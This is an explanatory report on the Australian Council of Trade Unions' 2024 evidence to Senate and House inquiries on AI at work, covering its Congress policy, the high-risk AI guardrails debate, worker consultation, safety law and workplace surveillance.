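# The ACTU's evidence to Australia's parliamentary inquiries on AI and work under Sally McManus

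## The ACTU, the two inquiries and the policy behind the evidence

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU) is the national body to which most Australian unions belong. In 2024 it gave evidence to two federal parliamentary inquiries that dealt with artificial intelligence. The Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (the Senate inquiry) looked at AI across the economy and reported in November 2024. A House of Representatives committee examined the digital transformation of workplaces (the House inquiry) and tabled its report, *The Future of Work*, in February 2025. The ACTU wanted binding law on AI and a say for workers before employers introduce the technology. Sally McManus was ACTU Secretary throughout, but she is on neither inquiry's witness list. Joseph Mitchell, an Assistant Secretary, led the ACTU's witnesses at both.

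### The ACTU and its leaders

The ACTU's affiliated unions recruit workers, bargain with employers and run their own affairs. The ACTU speaks for them jointly, above all to governments. Every three years the affiliates send delegates to the ACTU Congress, which has final authority over policy and elects the leadership. According to the ACTU (2024), more than 1,000 delegates represented over 38 unions and nearly 1.8 million workers at the June 2024 Congress in Adelaide. They re-elected McManus and Mitchell unopposed.

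McManus had been ACTU Secretary since 2017. On 28 July 2026 the ACTU (2026) announced that she and the President, Michele O'Neil, would step down. Capital Brief reported in *ACTU leadership to quit this year* that the reasons they gave reporters included AI, growing support for far-right politics and falling living standards. Two weeks later the ACTU Executive appointed Melissa Donnelly, National Secretary of the Community and Public Sector Union, as Secretary-elect. McManus would step down on 30 August and Donnelly would take over the next day (ACTU 2026).

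The ACTU gave all of its 2024 evidence during McManus's time, though Mitchell did most of the speaking. He was still speaking for the ACTU on AI in November 2026, in *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, after the prime minister promised a law with mandatory protections.

### What a committee can and cannot do

A parliamentary committee is a small group of members whom parliament asks to look into a subject, within limits set by terms of reference. The committee can call witnesses, ask for documents and publish what it learns, but it cannot pass a law or make a minister act.

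Evidence reaches them in two main forms. A submission is a written document, and anyone may send one. A hearing is by invitation: witnesses answer questions, usually in public, and the transcript goes into Hansard, the parliamentary record. A witness who has no answer ready can take the question "on notice" and write back later. (The Senate inquiry published 59 sets of such answers, none of them from the ACTU.)

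The committee then writes a report with advisory recommendations to the government, and members who disagree can attach a dissent. Finally, ministers give parliament a formal response to the recommendations. Even a favourable response doesn't change the law, since both chambers would still have to pass a bill. Some reports go a long time without a response. *Completed inquiries and reports*, from the House Select Committee on Workforce Australia Employment Services, lists a final report that the government answered after seven months and an interim report of March 2023 marked "No response to date". Both AI inquiries received responses, the Senate's from the Australian Government (2026) and the House's through the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations.

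### The Senate inquiry

The Senate created its committee on 26 March 2024 for this one inquiry. It set seven terms of reference, which the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, in *Introduction and background*, reprints in full:

- recent trends and opportunities in AI, generative AI in particular
- risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error
- other countries' approaches to reducing the risks
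- ways to use AI for the benefit of citizens, the environment or economic growth
- the growth of a responsible Australian AI industry
- threats to democracy and to trust in institutions
- effects on the environment

Workers, wages and jobs are not on the list, so a union had to make its case under "risks and harms" or argue that workers were among the citizens who ought to benefit. The committee still gave a chapter of its final report to industry, business and workers.

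The committee took 245 public submissions and held six hearings between May and September 2024, five in Canberra and one in Sydney. On 17 September, the Senate extended the committee's deadline from 19 September to 26 November so that senators could see whether generative AI had any effect on the American election. They concluded that it had little effect. An interim report on AI and elections came out in October.

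Tony Sheldon, a Labor senator from New South Wales, chaired the committee, with David Shoebridge of the Greens as deputy. The Parliament of Australia's *Members* page lists the other members at the end as Lisa Darmanin of Labor, the independent David Pocock, and James McGrath and Linda Reynolds of the Coalition (the Liberal and National parties, then in opposition). Darmanin had replaced Fatima Payman in July. With two of the six members, Labor could not carry a report alone. Shoebridge and Pocock added comments to the final report, and McGrath and Reynolds dissented. In their *Dissenting report*, they agreed that governing AI was among the century's greatest policy challenges, but wanted a framework that protected cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions without hindering AI's opportunities.

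### The House inquiry

The second inquiry was entirely about work. Tony Burke, the Labor minister for employment and workplace relations, referred it to the House Standing Committee on Employment, Education and Training, which adopted it on 9 April 2024 and asked for submissions by 21 June. The committee was to study the rapid uptake of machine learning and automated decision-making (software that makes a decision about a person, or a substantial part of it) in the workplace. The terms of reference were already close to a union agenda. In its *Submission to House of Reps inquiry into digital transformation of workplaces* (2024), the media workers' union, MEAA, summarised them as including managerial prerogative, labour rights, workers' ability to organise, procedural fairness, discrimination and dignity at work.

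Lisa Chesters, the Labor member for Bendigo, chaired the committee, and Terry Young of the Coalition was her deputy. The Parliament of Australia's *Members* list for the committee's earlier inquiry, on AI in education, shows ten members: six from Labor, three from the Coalition and one independent, Zoe Daniel. The House Standing Committee on Employment, Education and Training's *Public Hearings* page lists eleven hearings from 26 June to 1 November 2024, all but one in Canberra. Chesters tabled the report, with its 21 recommendations, on 11 February 2025. The committee had little time to press the government on them because it ceased to exist on 28 March 2025, when the House dissolved for the election.

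### How much persuading was there to do?

Several of the parliamentarians who heard the evidence came from the union movement. Sheldon had been national secretary of the Transport Workers' Union before he entered the Senate, and Darmanin had led a branch of the Australian Services Union. Chesters had been an organiser for United Voice, which later merged into the United Workers Union. Each of the three unions, or its successor, took part in at least one of the inquiries.

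This makes agreement between the ACTU and the committees' Labor members rather weak evidence that the testimony changed anybody's mind. Sheldon, for example, would already have known what transport workers think of being managed by an app. Shoebridge and Pocock are a better test, since neither belonged to Labor and the Senate majority depended on them.

People who already agreed with the testimony could still draw cases and wording from it, and union themes did appear in questions to other witnesses. The Parliament of Australia's *Submissions and additional information* list describes a question Darmanin asked Amazon at the hearing of 16 August 2024 as being about "reasonable limits on worker surveillance". Two months earlier, the ACTU Congress had resolved to seek "reasonable limits on worker-surveillance" in law and in bargaining. The phrase is common enough that the match could be chance.

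The ACTU also had ways to reach the government outside the committees. When McManus and O'Neil announced their departure, the workplace relations minister, Amanda Rishworth, credited them in *Statement on ACTU leadership* with helping the government shape several new workplace laws, including minimum standards for gig workers and a right to disconnect. A later change in AI policy that matches an ACTU request may result more from that relationship than from Mitchell's evidence to the committees.

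### Who gave the evidence

The ACTU's written evidence to the Senate inquiry is Submission 64. At least nine other union bodies also made submissions, including the unions for nurses, shop workers, finance staff, manufacturing workers and journalists. So did the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, the Tech Council of Australia, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

Mitchell appeared before the senators in Sydney on 21 May 2024. The committee's final report, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), lists four other witnesses under the ACTU. Sunil Kemppi was its senior legal and industrial officer, while Vince Caughley, Bernard Smith and Jack Boutros came from affiliates. In its release for the day, the ACTU (2024) named the Shop, Distributive and Allied Employees' Association, the Transport Workers' Union and the National Tertiary Education Union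 as giving evidence alongside it. Smith was a branch secretary of the shop workers' union and Boutros a campaigner for the transport workers, so by elimination Caughley represented the university staff. Neither the transport union nor the university union has its own submission on the public list, so they took part through the ACTU's session. The Tech Council gave evidence on the same day.

Mitchell appeared before the House inquiry in Canberra on 9 August 2024 with Liam Byrne, who coordinated the ACTU's project on future work and unionism. Boutros appeared again, and this time the group included Utsav Bhattarai and Benjamin Fairless, whom the Parliament of Australia's *Public hearings* list describes as transport gig workers. Gig workers take jobs one at a time through an app, and software often assigns the work, so the two could speak from experience about algorithmic management (the use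 of software to hire, roster, direct or dismiss people). Other unions, including Donnelly's, had their own hearings. Two employer groups, the Business Council of Australia and the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, had appeared on 19 July.

### The 2024 Congress policy

Congress met in June, between the two appearances, and set out what the union movement wanted on AI. The ACTU's policy, *Artificial Intelligence*, has more than seventy numbered paragraphs, on subjects ranging from workers' compensation to Indigenous cultural property. Delegates agreed that AI could raise productivity and pay, and make workplaces safer by predicting hazards. They wanted it to augment work rather than eliminate it, and they wanted the workers who use it to share in the gains.

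The policy's best-known line is "There must never be a decision about us without us." Employers would have to consult workers before making a final decision to bring in AI. Congress also wanted workers to take part in the decision itself, which goes further than consultation, since an employer can consult workers and then proceed unchanged. To strengthen this demand, delegates called for an end to legal limits on what unions and employers may bargain over, and for clear powers to settle disputes about AI under the Fair Work Act, Australia's main workplace statute.

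The ACTU's policy is that rules on AI must be legally binding and that voluntary codes are not enough. A worker affected by an automated decision would have a right to know how, why and by whom it was made, and to challenge it inside and outside the firm. The employer would remain responsible and could not "hide behind the veil" of a machine having made the decision. Suppliers of software that leads to unfair or discriminatory results could also be liable. Contractors would have the same rights as employees, which matters a great deal for gig workers. A National AI Authority would coordinate policy across government.

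For some occupations, Congress went further and said workers should have the right to reject AI completely, in the public interest, where its use would be inappropriate or carry undue risk. The only example is medical decision-making. The policy leaves open whether a single nurse could refuse or only the whole workforce, and how to settle disagreements about what the public interest requires. An employer could fairly object that patients also have an interest in a diagnostic tool that works, and that staff whose jobs the tool threatens are not neutral judges of it. The unions would presumably reply that hospital managers are not neutral either.

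Congress also called the choice between rights-based and risk-based AI laws a false one, and asked for a rights-based approach "buttressed by a risk-based approach". A risk-based law sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do and puts heavy duties only on the dangerous ones. A rights-based law starts from what people are entitled to, such as privacy or an explanation, whatever the system's rating. Putting rights first matters when, for example, a regulator has rated a rostering program low-risk. A worker whose shifts it cuts might have no claim to an explanation under a purely risk-based scheme, but she would have one under the Congress policy. The Australian government was by then moving towards a risk-based scheme, so much depended for the ACTU on whether AI at work would count as high-risk.

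One paragraph addresses a concern more common among AI researchers than unionists. Delegates noted that "alignment", the work of making AI systems pursue human objectives, was developing more slowly than AI itself, though they did not say by how much. They concluded that AI needs responsible human oversight and that workers should have input into how it is developed and used.

### What carried over into the evidence

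Mitchell spoke to the senators two weeks before Congress met, so the policy cannot formally have been his brief, but its main points were evidently already in place. In the ACTU's release that day he said, "There should be no decision about us without us," which delegates would adopt almost word for word. He also named surveillance, hiring and firing by algorithm, discrimination and the theft of creative work as the risks to deal with, all of which are in the policy.

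In its written submission to the House inquiry, due after Congress, the ACTU borrowed directly from the Congress policy. It asked for the national authority and justified it with Congress's own phrase, a "coordinated national and unified policy approach". According to the *Opportunities* chapter of the House report, Mitchell argued at the August hearing that employers should share productivity gains through higher wages and better conditions, another of the policy's themes.

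The evidence was softer than the policy on some points. The policy lists an unqualified right to "work free of surveillance", although a later paragraph proposes only reasonable limits. In May, Mitchell complained about "unreasonable" surveillance, which is easier to defend, since few people would forbid a bank to log who opens its customers' accounts. He also did not mention alignment or a right to refuse AI in his statement that day.

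## Should AI that affects workers' rights count as high-risk?

In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten binding duties, which it called mandatory guardrails, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. Other AI would be largely exempt, so even strict guardrails would do little for job applicants if the definition of high-risk left out hiring software. Mitchell had already appeared before both committees, so their members had to work out for themselves how his evidence applied to the government's definition.

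### The government's proposal

The scheme comes from *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a public consultation paper by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In an earlier consultation, most submissions had argued that voluntary ethics principles were no longer enough for high-risk uses, and the department agreed. The government therefore already accepted that some AI needed binding rules, and the ACTU had to persuade it that those rules should cover AI at work.

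The department proposed to apply the guardrails to all general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with it. For other systems, the test would be the intended or foreseeable use. An organisation would have to consider the risk of harm to:

- a person's human rights, under Australian law or the country's international obligations
- a person's physical or mental health or safety
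- a person's legal position or reputation, or something of similar weight
- groups of people, including the collective rights of cultural groups
- the economy, society, the environment or the rule of law

Organisations would then assess for themselves how severe the harm could be, how many people it might affect, how likely it was and how well any safeguards worked. An employer would therefore be the first to judge whether its own hiring software was high-risk.

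The department also asked whether the law should list high-risk uses instead of defining them by principles, as the European Union does and Canada was planning to do. Principles can cover uses that nobody has thought of yet, but it is easier to dispute what they cover. A list is clearer, though it may include harmless software. The EU therefore exempts some AI, such as systems that perform a narrow procedural task.

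Under the guardrails, an organisation with a high-risk system would have to:

1. publish an accountability process, with clear responsibilities for staff
2. identify risks and reduce them
3. secure the system and check the quality and origin of its data
4. test the system before release and monitor it afterwards
5. make sure that people can understand the system, oversee it and step in
6. tell people when AI makes or informs a decision about them, when they are dealing with AI and when AI has generated content
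7. give those affected a way to complain or challenge a decision
8. share information about the system with other firms in its supply chain
9. keep records that outsiders can check
10. carry out a conformity assessment to show that it complies

The duties to inform people and hear their challenges come close to what the ACTU Congress had asked for in June. The department offered much less on worker voice (the ACTU's term for workers' say over AI), writing only that "consideration should also be given" to including workers when an organisation assesses the effects of AI in the workplace. It also left open whether developers could do their own conformity assessments. A high-risk label would have given workers information and a complaints process, but no say in whether their employer bought the software.

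The guardrails could be put into law in three ways. Under Option 1, the government would add them to existing laws, sector by sector. Option 2 was a framework law with shared definitions and duties, which would become enforceable only as other laws were amended to refer to it. Option 3 was a new AI Act, enforceable in its own right and overseen by an independent regulator. An existing law could take precedence over the Act where it already served the same purpose.

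### The case for including work

The argument starts from the claim that AI affects decisions that matter a great deal to workers. Mitchell, for the ACTU, told the senators that AI could end up managing the workforce in almost every industry. In August he was more specific, listing recruitment, promotion, termination and task allocation as high-risk uses in his evidence to the House inquiry, as Brandon How reported in *Union backs EU-style AI authority for Australia*. The department took a similar view, writing that AI could substantially affect people's opportunities through hiring, promotion, transfers, pay and dismissal. Deakin Law School told the Senate inquiry that employers already used AI widely to automate recruitment, layoffs and rostering.

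The next premise is that workers are badly placed to protect themselves, because employers have more bargaining power and know more about the software. The Senate committee supplied this premise itself, citing no witness for it in the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on industry, business and workers*, the final report's chapter on work. Mitchell had made the related point that AI would "create new power dynamics" and exaggerate existing ones, but the committee was describing an imbalance that exists before anyone installs AI.

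The committee called the employment relationship "unique" in this respect, which is too strong. A borrower knows less than the bank about why a program refused her a loan, and the EU and Canada both treat AI in credit decisions as high-risk. Unequal bargaining power is the traditional reason for having labour law at all, so it can't by itself justify another law for AI. The point about information is better, because a worker who doesn't know that a program ranked her last for promotion has no reason to complain, and if she finds out, she may be unable to prove why it happened. The department had identified the same problem with relying on existing legal remedies.

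Finally, the committee argued from the department's example of payroll software that a general definition might miss harmful uses. Mitchell had warned the House inquiry of gaps in legislation if the government did not coordinate its AI policy. The government had not yet published its definition, so he could hardly have been criticising it.

The ACTU helped to show how employers were starting to use AI to manage work, but the senators supplied most of the reasoning for naming work in the definition of high-risk AI. As a former union official, the committee's chair would have been familiar with that reasoning.

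### What the two committees recommended

Three of the thirteen recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) bear directly on the definition and the law behind it:

- **Recommendation 1:** The government should follow Option 3 and pass a new AI law, covering the whole economy, to regulate high-risk uses.
- **Recommendation 2:** That legislation should take "a principles-based approach to defining high-risk AI uses", together with "a non-exhaustive list of explicitly defined high-risk AI uses".
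- **Recommendation 5:** Whichever approach the government chose, the final definition should clearly include "the use of AI that impacts on the rights of people at work".

The House committee's *The Future of Work* (Parliament of Australia, 2025) recommended that the government "classify AI systems used for employment related purposes as high-risk". It named recruitment, referral, hiring, remuneration, promotion, training, apprenticeship, transfer and termination. The committee also wanted the government to adopt the guardrails, but it did not choose among the three legal options in that recommendation.

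The House list is almost word for word the employment entry in the department's summary of high-risk uses in the EU and Canada. It omits task allocation and surveillance, both of which Mitchell had raised. This suggests the committee took its wording from the department rather than the ACTU, even though the result was close to what the ACTU wanted. The list begins with "including", so other employment purposes could still qualify.

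The House definition depends on what an employer uses the system for, while the Senate definition depends on how the system affects people's rights. Suppose a supermarket installs AI cameras to catch shoplifters and later uses the footage to discipline a cashier. The Senate wording would plausibly cover the cameras because they now affect her rights at work. Under the House wording, the supermarket could argue that it had bought them for security. The House wording might also classify a program that books rooms for training courses as high-risk, because its purpose is employment-related, even though it is unlikely to affect anybody's rights.

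### A CV scanner and a payroll program

The department said software that scans CVs and decides whether applicants are suitable for a job "would be considered" high-risk because it could keep people out of work and discriminate against certain groups. The senators reported this more cautiously, saying such a use "could be" high-risk. The department had in mind earlier résumé-reviewing software that had systematically discriminated against women applying for software engineering jobs.

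Under the guardrails, the developer would have to look for bias in the training data, test the scanner before selling it and tell the employer about its limitations. The employer would have to tell applicants that AI had informed the decision and give rejected applicants a way to challenge it. Someone who could interpret the scanner's output would have to be able to intervene.

All three definitions seem to cover the CV scanner, but Recommendation 5 is weaker because it refers to people "at work", and a job applicant is not yet at work, at least not for that employer. The senators plainly meant to include recruitment, since they discuss CV scanning as a workplace use. The House wording is safer because it names recruitment and hiring.

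The department thought a system that pre-fills payroll information from existing time and attendance data was unlikely to be high-risk. The senators found this "concerning" because a mistake could severely infringe an employee's rights and economic security. They added that the example showed the danger of trying to "pick and choose" which workplace uses should carry duties of consultation, transparency and accountability.

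The committee was right that a missed wage can do serious harm, particularly to someone with no savings. But it objected to treating the automation of payroll as "inherently lower risk", which was a broader claim than the department had made. The department had described one narrow task and called it "unlikely" to be high-risk. Under the department's test, the risk would also depend on how likely an error was and what safeguards were in place. The risk is fairly small if a payroll officer checks each entry before paying anyone, but the result could well be different if the software pays thousands of casual workers with nobody checking.

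An underpaid worker can, with some effort, check her payslip against the hours she worked. A rejected applicant usually gets a short email and has no idea how the scanner ranked the other candidates. Existing law is more likely to correct the payroll error because somebody can see it. The case for new duties is therefore stronger for the scanner, even though a payroll failure might cost more people money.

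Under Recommendation 5, the payroll program would count as high-risk only if its effect on rights were large enough, and the committee did not define how large that is. The House recommendation points more clearly towards including the program, because it lists "remuneration" and has no exemption for minor tasks. An exemption like the EU's would probably exclude simple pre-filling but still cover software that sets people's pay.

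### Objections from the Coalition and business

McGrath and Reynolds, the two Coalition senators, opposed Recommendation 5. They did not accept that all uses of AI by "people at work" should count as high-risk. They thought such a rule would create red tape and either reduce the productivity gains from AI or "water down" the requirements for the really dangerous cases.

Recommendation 5 applies only to AI that affects workers' rights, whoever operates it. Most AI that people use at work does not affect those rights. For example, an employer would not have to meet the ten guardrails because an accountant asked a chatbot to tidy up a letter.

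The objection has some force against the committee's reasoning. A risk-based law has to choose among workplace uses, and if choosing is a mistake, then perhaps all of them should carry duties, which is roughly what the Coalition senators feared. The committee also wanted the definition to cover any use that "may impact" people's rights at work, without specifying how serious the impact must be. That would include a program that sometimes records annual leave on the wrong date, and a conformity assessment for such a program would be hard to justify.

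McGrath and Reynolds did not explain how a wide definition would weaken the rules for serious cases. Presumably parliament would soften the duties to make them reasonable for ordinary office software, or the regulator would have too many systems to inspect. Both are plausible, though the department had already tried to limit the problem by making risk controls proportionate to the severity and likelihood of harm.

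The Coalition senators also pointed to forecasts that AI could create 200,000 jobs and add up to $115 billion a year to the economy. The department gave a range of $45 billion to $115 billion for generative AI, taken from a report by Microsoft and the Tech Council of Australia. Both bodies have a stake in how AI's benefits are forecast. The total also doesn't measure how much of the gain Australia would lose by regulating CV scanners.

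Several business bodies preferred to rely on existing law. The dissenting senators, McGrath and Reynolds, quoted the Financial Services Council, which didn't want red tape where an industry's own rules already dealt with the risks. The Governance Institute of Australia suggested adapting the corporations, privacy and consumer laws. The Digital Industry Group wanted the government to clarify and strengthen existing rules before passing AI-specific ones. The two senators concluded that an AI Act should be a last resort, to fill gaps that amendments to other laws could not.

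The technology industry's association, the AIIA, likewise emphasised productivity and responsible uptake in its *Submission to the Inquiry into the Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (2024). After the House inquiry published its report, the business lobby attacked some of the proposals, saying they would increase "union power by stifling innovation", according to InnovationAus' *Committee calls for sweeping changes to workplace AI rules*.

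The best argument for relying on existing law at work is that a discriminatory rejection or an underpayment can already be unlawful, whether or not software was involved. A second set of rules could add cost and confusion without making either any more unlawful. The department accepted that a new Act carried a real risk of duplication. But it also found that many existing laws apply to the organisation using AI rather than the one that built it, and often take effect only after somebody has suffered harm. An employer that buys a biased scanner may be unable to see the bias, let alone correct it, so requiring the developer to test for it would add to existing protections.

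The dissenting senators themselves quoted the department's January 2024 admission that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", and called the government's failure to act since then a disgrace. Their position is not contradictory, because the government could act by amending existing laws, but the admission weakens the case for relying on those laws as they stood.

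### An AI Act and a National AI Authority

The ACTU wanted a new public body as well as binding rules. In its House submission, it said the National AI Authority's policy should balance innovation and development with risk, regulation and rights. At the August hearing, Mitchell compared the proposed body with the EU's arrangements and said it should produce policies that applied across industries. (In the EU, an AI Office inside the European Commission shares enforcement with authorities in the member states.)

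Option 3 would have met part of this request. The department envisaged an independent regulator that would enforce the guardrails where existing regulators left a gap, and build expertise to share with them. However, the government could have given the job to an existing regulator with wider powers. The ACTU's authority would also have coordinated AI policy across government, a bigger role than enforcing the ten guardrails.

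The senators endorsed an AI Act by recommending Option 3, which also implied some kind of independent regulator. Neither they nor the House committee, which made 21 recommendations, proposed a National AI Authority. The House committee's closest proposal was to add members to the department's AI Expert Group, a temporary panel that advised on the guardrails. The committee asked for "greater industry representation" and did not mention unions.

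The ACTU later called again for AI regulation, through a National Artificial Intelligence Authority, in *Unions seizing the opportunities of AI and protecting the fair go*. It also wanted employers to be required to reach agreements with staff before introducing AI. iTnews' *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs* reports that the ACTU argued these agreements would need the backing of both the authority and a national AI Act.

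## Consultation, safety duties and limits on surveillance

The "worker voice" that the ACTU wanted went beyond what a high-risk label would have given workers. The phrase can mean at least four powers:

- being informed: the employer tells workers what a system does and what data it uses
- being consulted: the employer asks for workers' views and considers them, but still makes the decision
- negotiating: the employer and the workers, usually through a union, agree on terms that bind both
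- refusing: workers can keep a system out, or decline to work under it

At the Senate hearing, Mitchell asked for all of these except refusal. The Parliament of Australia quotes him as wanting "transparency, consultation and negotiation around the impacts of AI in the workplace".

The ACTU repeated Congress's demand for a right to an explanation in its evidence to the House inquiry, according to *Additional challenges*, a chapter of the House report. Such a right mostly helps people whom the software has already treated badly. Liam Byrne of the ACTU also told the committee that many workers heard nothing about new technology before their employer introduced it. Neither committee recommended the right to reject AI, which Congress had claimed for some occupations.

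### When employers must already consult

In its response to the House report, the Australian Government (2026) said employers must consult under the Fair Work Act when they change rosters or hours, make significant changes to the workplace, or dismiss 15 or more employees for economic, technological or similar reasons.

Employers must consult workers before deciding on some changes, but only after deciding on others. Modern awards set minimum pay and conditions for an industry or occupation. Their standard clause on major change applies once the employer has made a "definite decision". The employer must then discuss the likely effects with workers and consider what they say, but by then it may already have signed the software contract. For roster changes, the employer must consult when it proposes the change, and must invite workers' views on how it would affect their family or caring responsibilities.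 Safety law also requires consultation while an employer is assessing a risk or proposing a change that may affect health or safety.

Whether introducing AI counts as a major change at all is also "unsettled", according to the House committee. The employer first decides whether it does, and workers who disagree can go to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, but only if they know about the software. Alysia Blackham, a legal academic, told the committee that many workers learn of automated decision-making or surveillance only after it has affected them or they have lost their job because of it.

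The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry argued that it is "not the place of the employment commission" to interfere with how an employer manages its own business, provided the employer does not force workers to do anything unjust or unreasonable. The Business Council of Australia added that employers who fail to consult will "naturally" suffer in performance and reputation. If so, many firms would probably consult without a new law. But an employer's reputation suffers only if somebody finds out that it failed to consult, and covert software makes that less likely.

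### A roster that ignores the school run

The government's September 2024 paper treated an automated rostering system that ignores caring duties as potentially high-risk. The Shop, Distributive and Allied Employees' Association, the retail union, told the senators about a similar problem. It said employers who send out rosters by app do not consult properly, even where the law or an enterprise agreement requires it. Casuals and part-timers with few guaranteed hours had to keep checking the app for shifts, including while caring for someone.

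The senators introduced this as evidence about "AI-led rostering systems", but the passage they quoted is about apps and computerisation. A manager who wrote the roster by hand and posted it to an app could cause much the same problems. The union's evidence therefore supports enforcing the existing rules on rosters more than it supports a special rule on AI.

Suppose a supermarket cashier collects her son from school at three, and new software that matches staff to expected sales puts her on a shift until six. If her employer only has to inform her, she learns that a program drew up the roster without any record of her caring duties. She can raise this with her manager, but she still has the shift.

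If the employer has to consult her, she can explain the clash before the roster takes effect. The law should already give her that chance if she works regular hours. The award clause leaves out people whose hours are irregular or unpredictable, so many of the casuals who keep checking the app get less protection. Consultation also requires an employer who understands the software. The Finance Sector Union told the House inquiry that an insurer had used AI to change rosters and then could not tell union members which data had led to the changes or why they were necessary.

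If her union had a right to negotiate, it could insist that the program treat declared caring hours as fixed and that a named manager be able to overrule the program. The ACTU later proposed AI agreements, which it said would also guarantee job security and retraining. A negotiated rule would make things harder for other staff, because somebody has to work from three to six. The union would have to choose between members with children and members who also want their afternoons free.

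A right to refuse would let workers reject the rostering software until it could account for caring duties. The supermarket would lose whatever the software saved, and a manager would go back to writing the cashier's roster and might also overlook her son's care. Refusal is most useful as a threat that makes the employer negotiate.

### Does worker voice make AI safer?

In Submission 64, the ACTU also told the senators that "worker voice mitigates several risks to working conditions" (pp. 6–7). It said that workplaces that had adopted AI were less likely to expose people to heavy loads, painful positions, loud noise, fumes, chemicals or long hours if they had a works council (an elected body representing staff), a union presence or health and safety structures. The passage quoted by the committee does not give the size of any of these reductions.

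The data probably come from an analysis that Cazes wrote for the OECD, since the two descriptions are so similar. Cazes found that among European employers using technologies with AI components, those with some form of worker representation had better working conditions and were more likely to give workers social support than those without. These differences were statistically significant, which means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they may still be small. The data are cross-sectional, so they describe workplaces at one point in time.

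This evidence shows an association, but the ACTU's word "mitigates" implies causation. Employers that treat their staff well may be more willing to deal with representatives and buy lifting equipment. Unions and safety committees may also have reduced noise and fumes years before employers installed AI. Most of the listed hazards, apart from long hours, have little to do with software. To test the claim, a researcher would have to follow workplaces before and after they adopted AI and see whether risks rose less where workers had representation.

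Other evidence that consultation helps is mostly anecdotal. The Victorian Trades Hall Council, the peak body for unions in Victoria, contrasted Swedish mining companies that involved workers in automation with British manufacturers that rushed it, laid off staff and had to rehire them months later. The council is an advocate and chose both cases, and mining differs from manufacturing in many ways.

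The Community and Public Sector Union gave the House inquiry a more informative example in Robodebt, a government scheme that used simple automation to calculate welfare debts and got many of them wrong. Managers did not consult staff before the rollout and repeatedly dismissed their concerns. The staff had seen a real problem, which is a good reason to consult them, but managers who ignored their warnings could also have ignored what they said in a consultation.

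### How safety law would apply

Mitchell was among several witnesses who suggested health and safety law as a model for managing AI at work. Its central duty requires a business to protect its workers' health and safety "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means weighing how likely a hazard is to cause harm, how serious the harm could be, what the business knows or ought to know about it, and what precautions are available. The business considers cost last, and may reject a precaution because of its cost only if that cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

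For example, warehouse software might set a picking rate that injures workers' backs. The operator can lower the rate without buying equipment, so it would struggle to show that doing so was impracticable, even though it would lose some output. The duty also covers mental health. The Australian Government lists low job control and unfair treatment, such as selective use of surveillance in managing performance, among the hazards that intrusive surveillance can create. Software designers and suppliers can also have duties.

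Workers can elect health and safety representatives, who may inspect the workplace and ask the employer for information about hazards. A trained representative can issue a notice requiring the employer to fix a breach, or direct colleagues to stop dangerous work. A worker can also stop work if she reasonably believes carrying on would expose her to a serious risk from an immediate or imminent hazard.

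This right to stop work is the closest Australian law comes to a general power to refuse AI, but it would seldom apply. A delivery rider could probably stop if an app sent him into a violent storm. An office worker under constant monitoring may become ill over many months, but would find it hard to show that the danger was imminent at any particular time. The cashier with the bad roster would usually have no grounds to stop work.

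Safety law also does little about harms that are unfair but not unsafe. The senators called the use of AI at work "fundamentally a matter of risk management and safety", which is true for the rider but much less so for a job applicant whom a CV scanner rejects because of her age. Michael Harmer, a workplace lawyer quoted by the committee, proposed requiring all reasonably practicable steps to ensure "not just safety, but fairness", but the committee did not adopt the idea.

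### What the senators recommended

In Recommendation 6, the committee asked the government to "extend and apply" Australia's current safety laws to the dangers AI creates at work. The committee noted that unions, local AI vendors, non-profits, workplace lawyers and think tanks supported this approach. It did not specify which provisions needed extending. Safe Work Australia, the tripartite body responsible for the model safety laws, told the House inquiry that employers should manage the risks of new software as they manage those of unguarded machinery. If the duties already cover AI, the recommendation mainly calls for guidance and enforcement.

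Recommendation 7 was that the government thoroughly consult workers, employers and their organisations on whether AI at work needed further regulation, and what kind. The recommendation covers government policymaking and would not require employers to consult workers about workplace decisions such as supermarket rosters.

The Coalition senators, McGrath and Reynolds, supported both recommendations with conditions. They wanted safety law to apply only to "legitimate" risks to health and safety, and rejected the Victorian Trades Hall Council's description of keystroke and email monitoring as "dehumanising, invasive and incompatible with fundamental rights". They were happy for the government to consult on policy, but thought it should not compel businesses that follow the relevant law to consult employees about how they innovate with AI.

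That last condition leaves more room for consultation than it seems to. Safety law already requires employers to consult workers on health and safety, and that duty would extend to AI if the law were applied to it. The two senators would presumably accept this for a machine that might crush someone's hand, but they would object to a general duty covering software that posed no danger.

On the day the Senate committee reported, the ACTU said in *Unions welcome plans to protect workers from AI misuse* (2024) that the report recommended "a positive duty on employers to identify and mitigate the risks of AI". None of the thirteen recommendations contains those words. The duty appears in the committee's reasoning just before Recommendation 6, as part of Australia's existing safety law. Extending that law to AI would extend the duty too, so the ACTU was right about the likely effect, although the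 committee had not formally recommended the duty.

The same release credited the report with establishing consultation rights for workers, which a committee has no power to do. McManus was more accurate in her quoted statement, where she supported the committee's "proposal to extend" the existing safety framework.

### Surveillance, and who gave evidence about it

Mitchell raised surveillance at both inquiries, but other unions supplied much of the detail. The Finance Sector Union described employers logging keystrokes, calls and the time spent on each task. According to *Data, privacy and surveillance*, another chapter of the House report, the union also said software had rated conversations as negative because a customer remarked that "unfortunately" the weather wasn't great, and the worker then had to answer for the rating.

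The Transport Workers' Union attributed the deaths of 18 gig workers since 2018 to the pressure of working under AI. The number alone doesn't show how much the software contributed, as opposed to traffic, inexperience or per-delivery pay. Utsav Bhattarai, the gig worker who appeared alongside the ACTU, had more direct evidence of a problem with automated management, because he had reported a safety problem through his app and received an irrelevant automated reply.

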